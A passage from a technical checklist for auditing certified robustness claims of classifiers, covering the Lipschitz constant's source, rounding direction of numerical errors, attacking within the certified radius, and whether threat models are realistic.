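2. Find the source of the constant. Exact search and proved upper bounds can support a certificate, but an estimate such as CLEVER cannot. The constant must cover the whole path from the original input to the gap between two scores, including any preparation steps and the factor of √2 where it applies. If the constant is local, it must hold throughout a ball at least as large as the certified radius.

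3. Check the direction of every numerical error. Norms and square roots should err upwards, and the margin and the final radius should err downwards. For a result from a solver, look for a separate check of the solution. The number format also matters, since a certificate for a 32-bit network does not automatically apply to a 16-bit copy.

4. Attack the classifier inside the certified radius, using the software and number format that will run in practice. One success refutes the certificate. It also helps to compare certificates with each other. If two inputs have different predicted classes, their certified radii cannot add up to more than the distance between them, because any input inside both balls would need to have both classes.

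5. Compare the certified changes with what an attacker could really do. A sticker that covers 5 by 5 pixels of a greyscale image can change it by an ℓ2 distance of up to 5, far beyond the usual radii. Someone altering a malicious file may be free to add hundreds of harmless words but unable to remove a single instruction, so a small ball around the file's features includes changes the attacker can't make and leaves out many that are easy.
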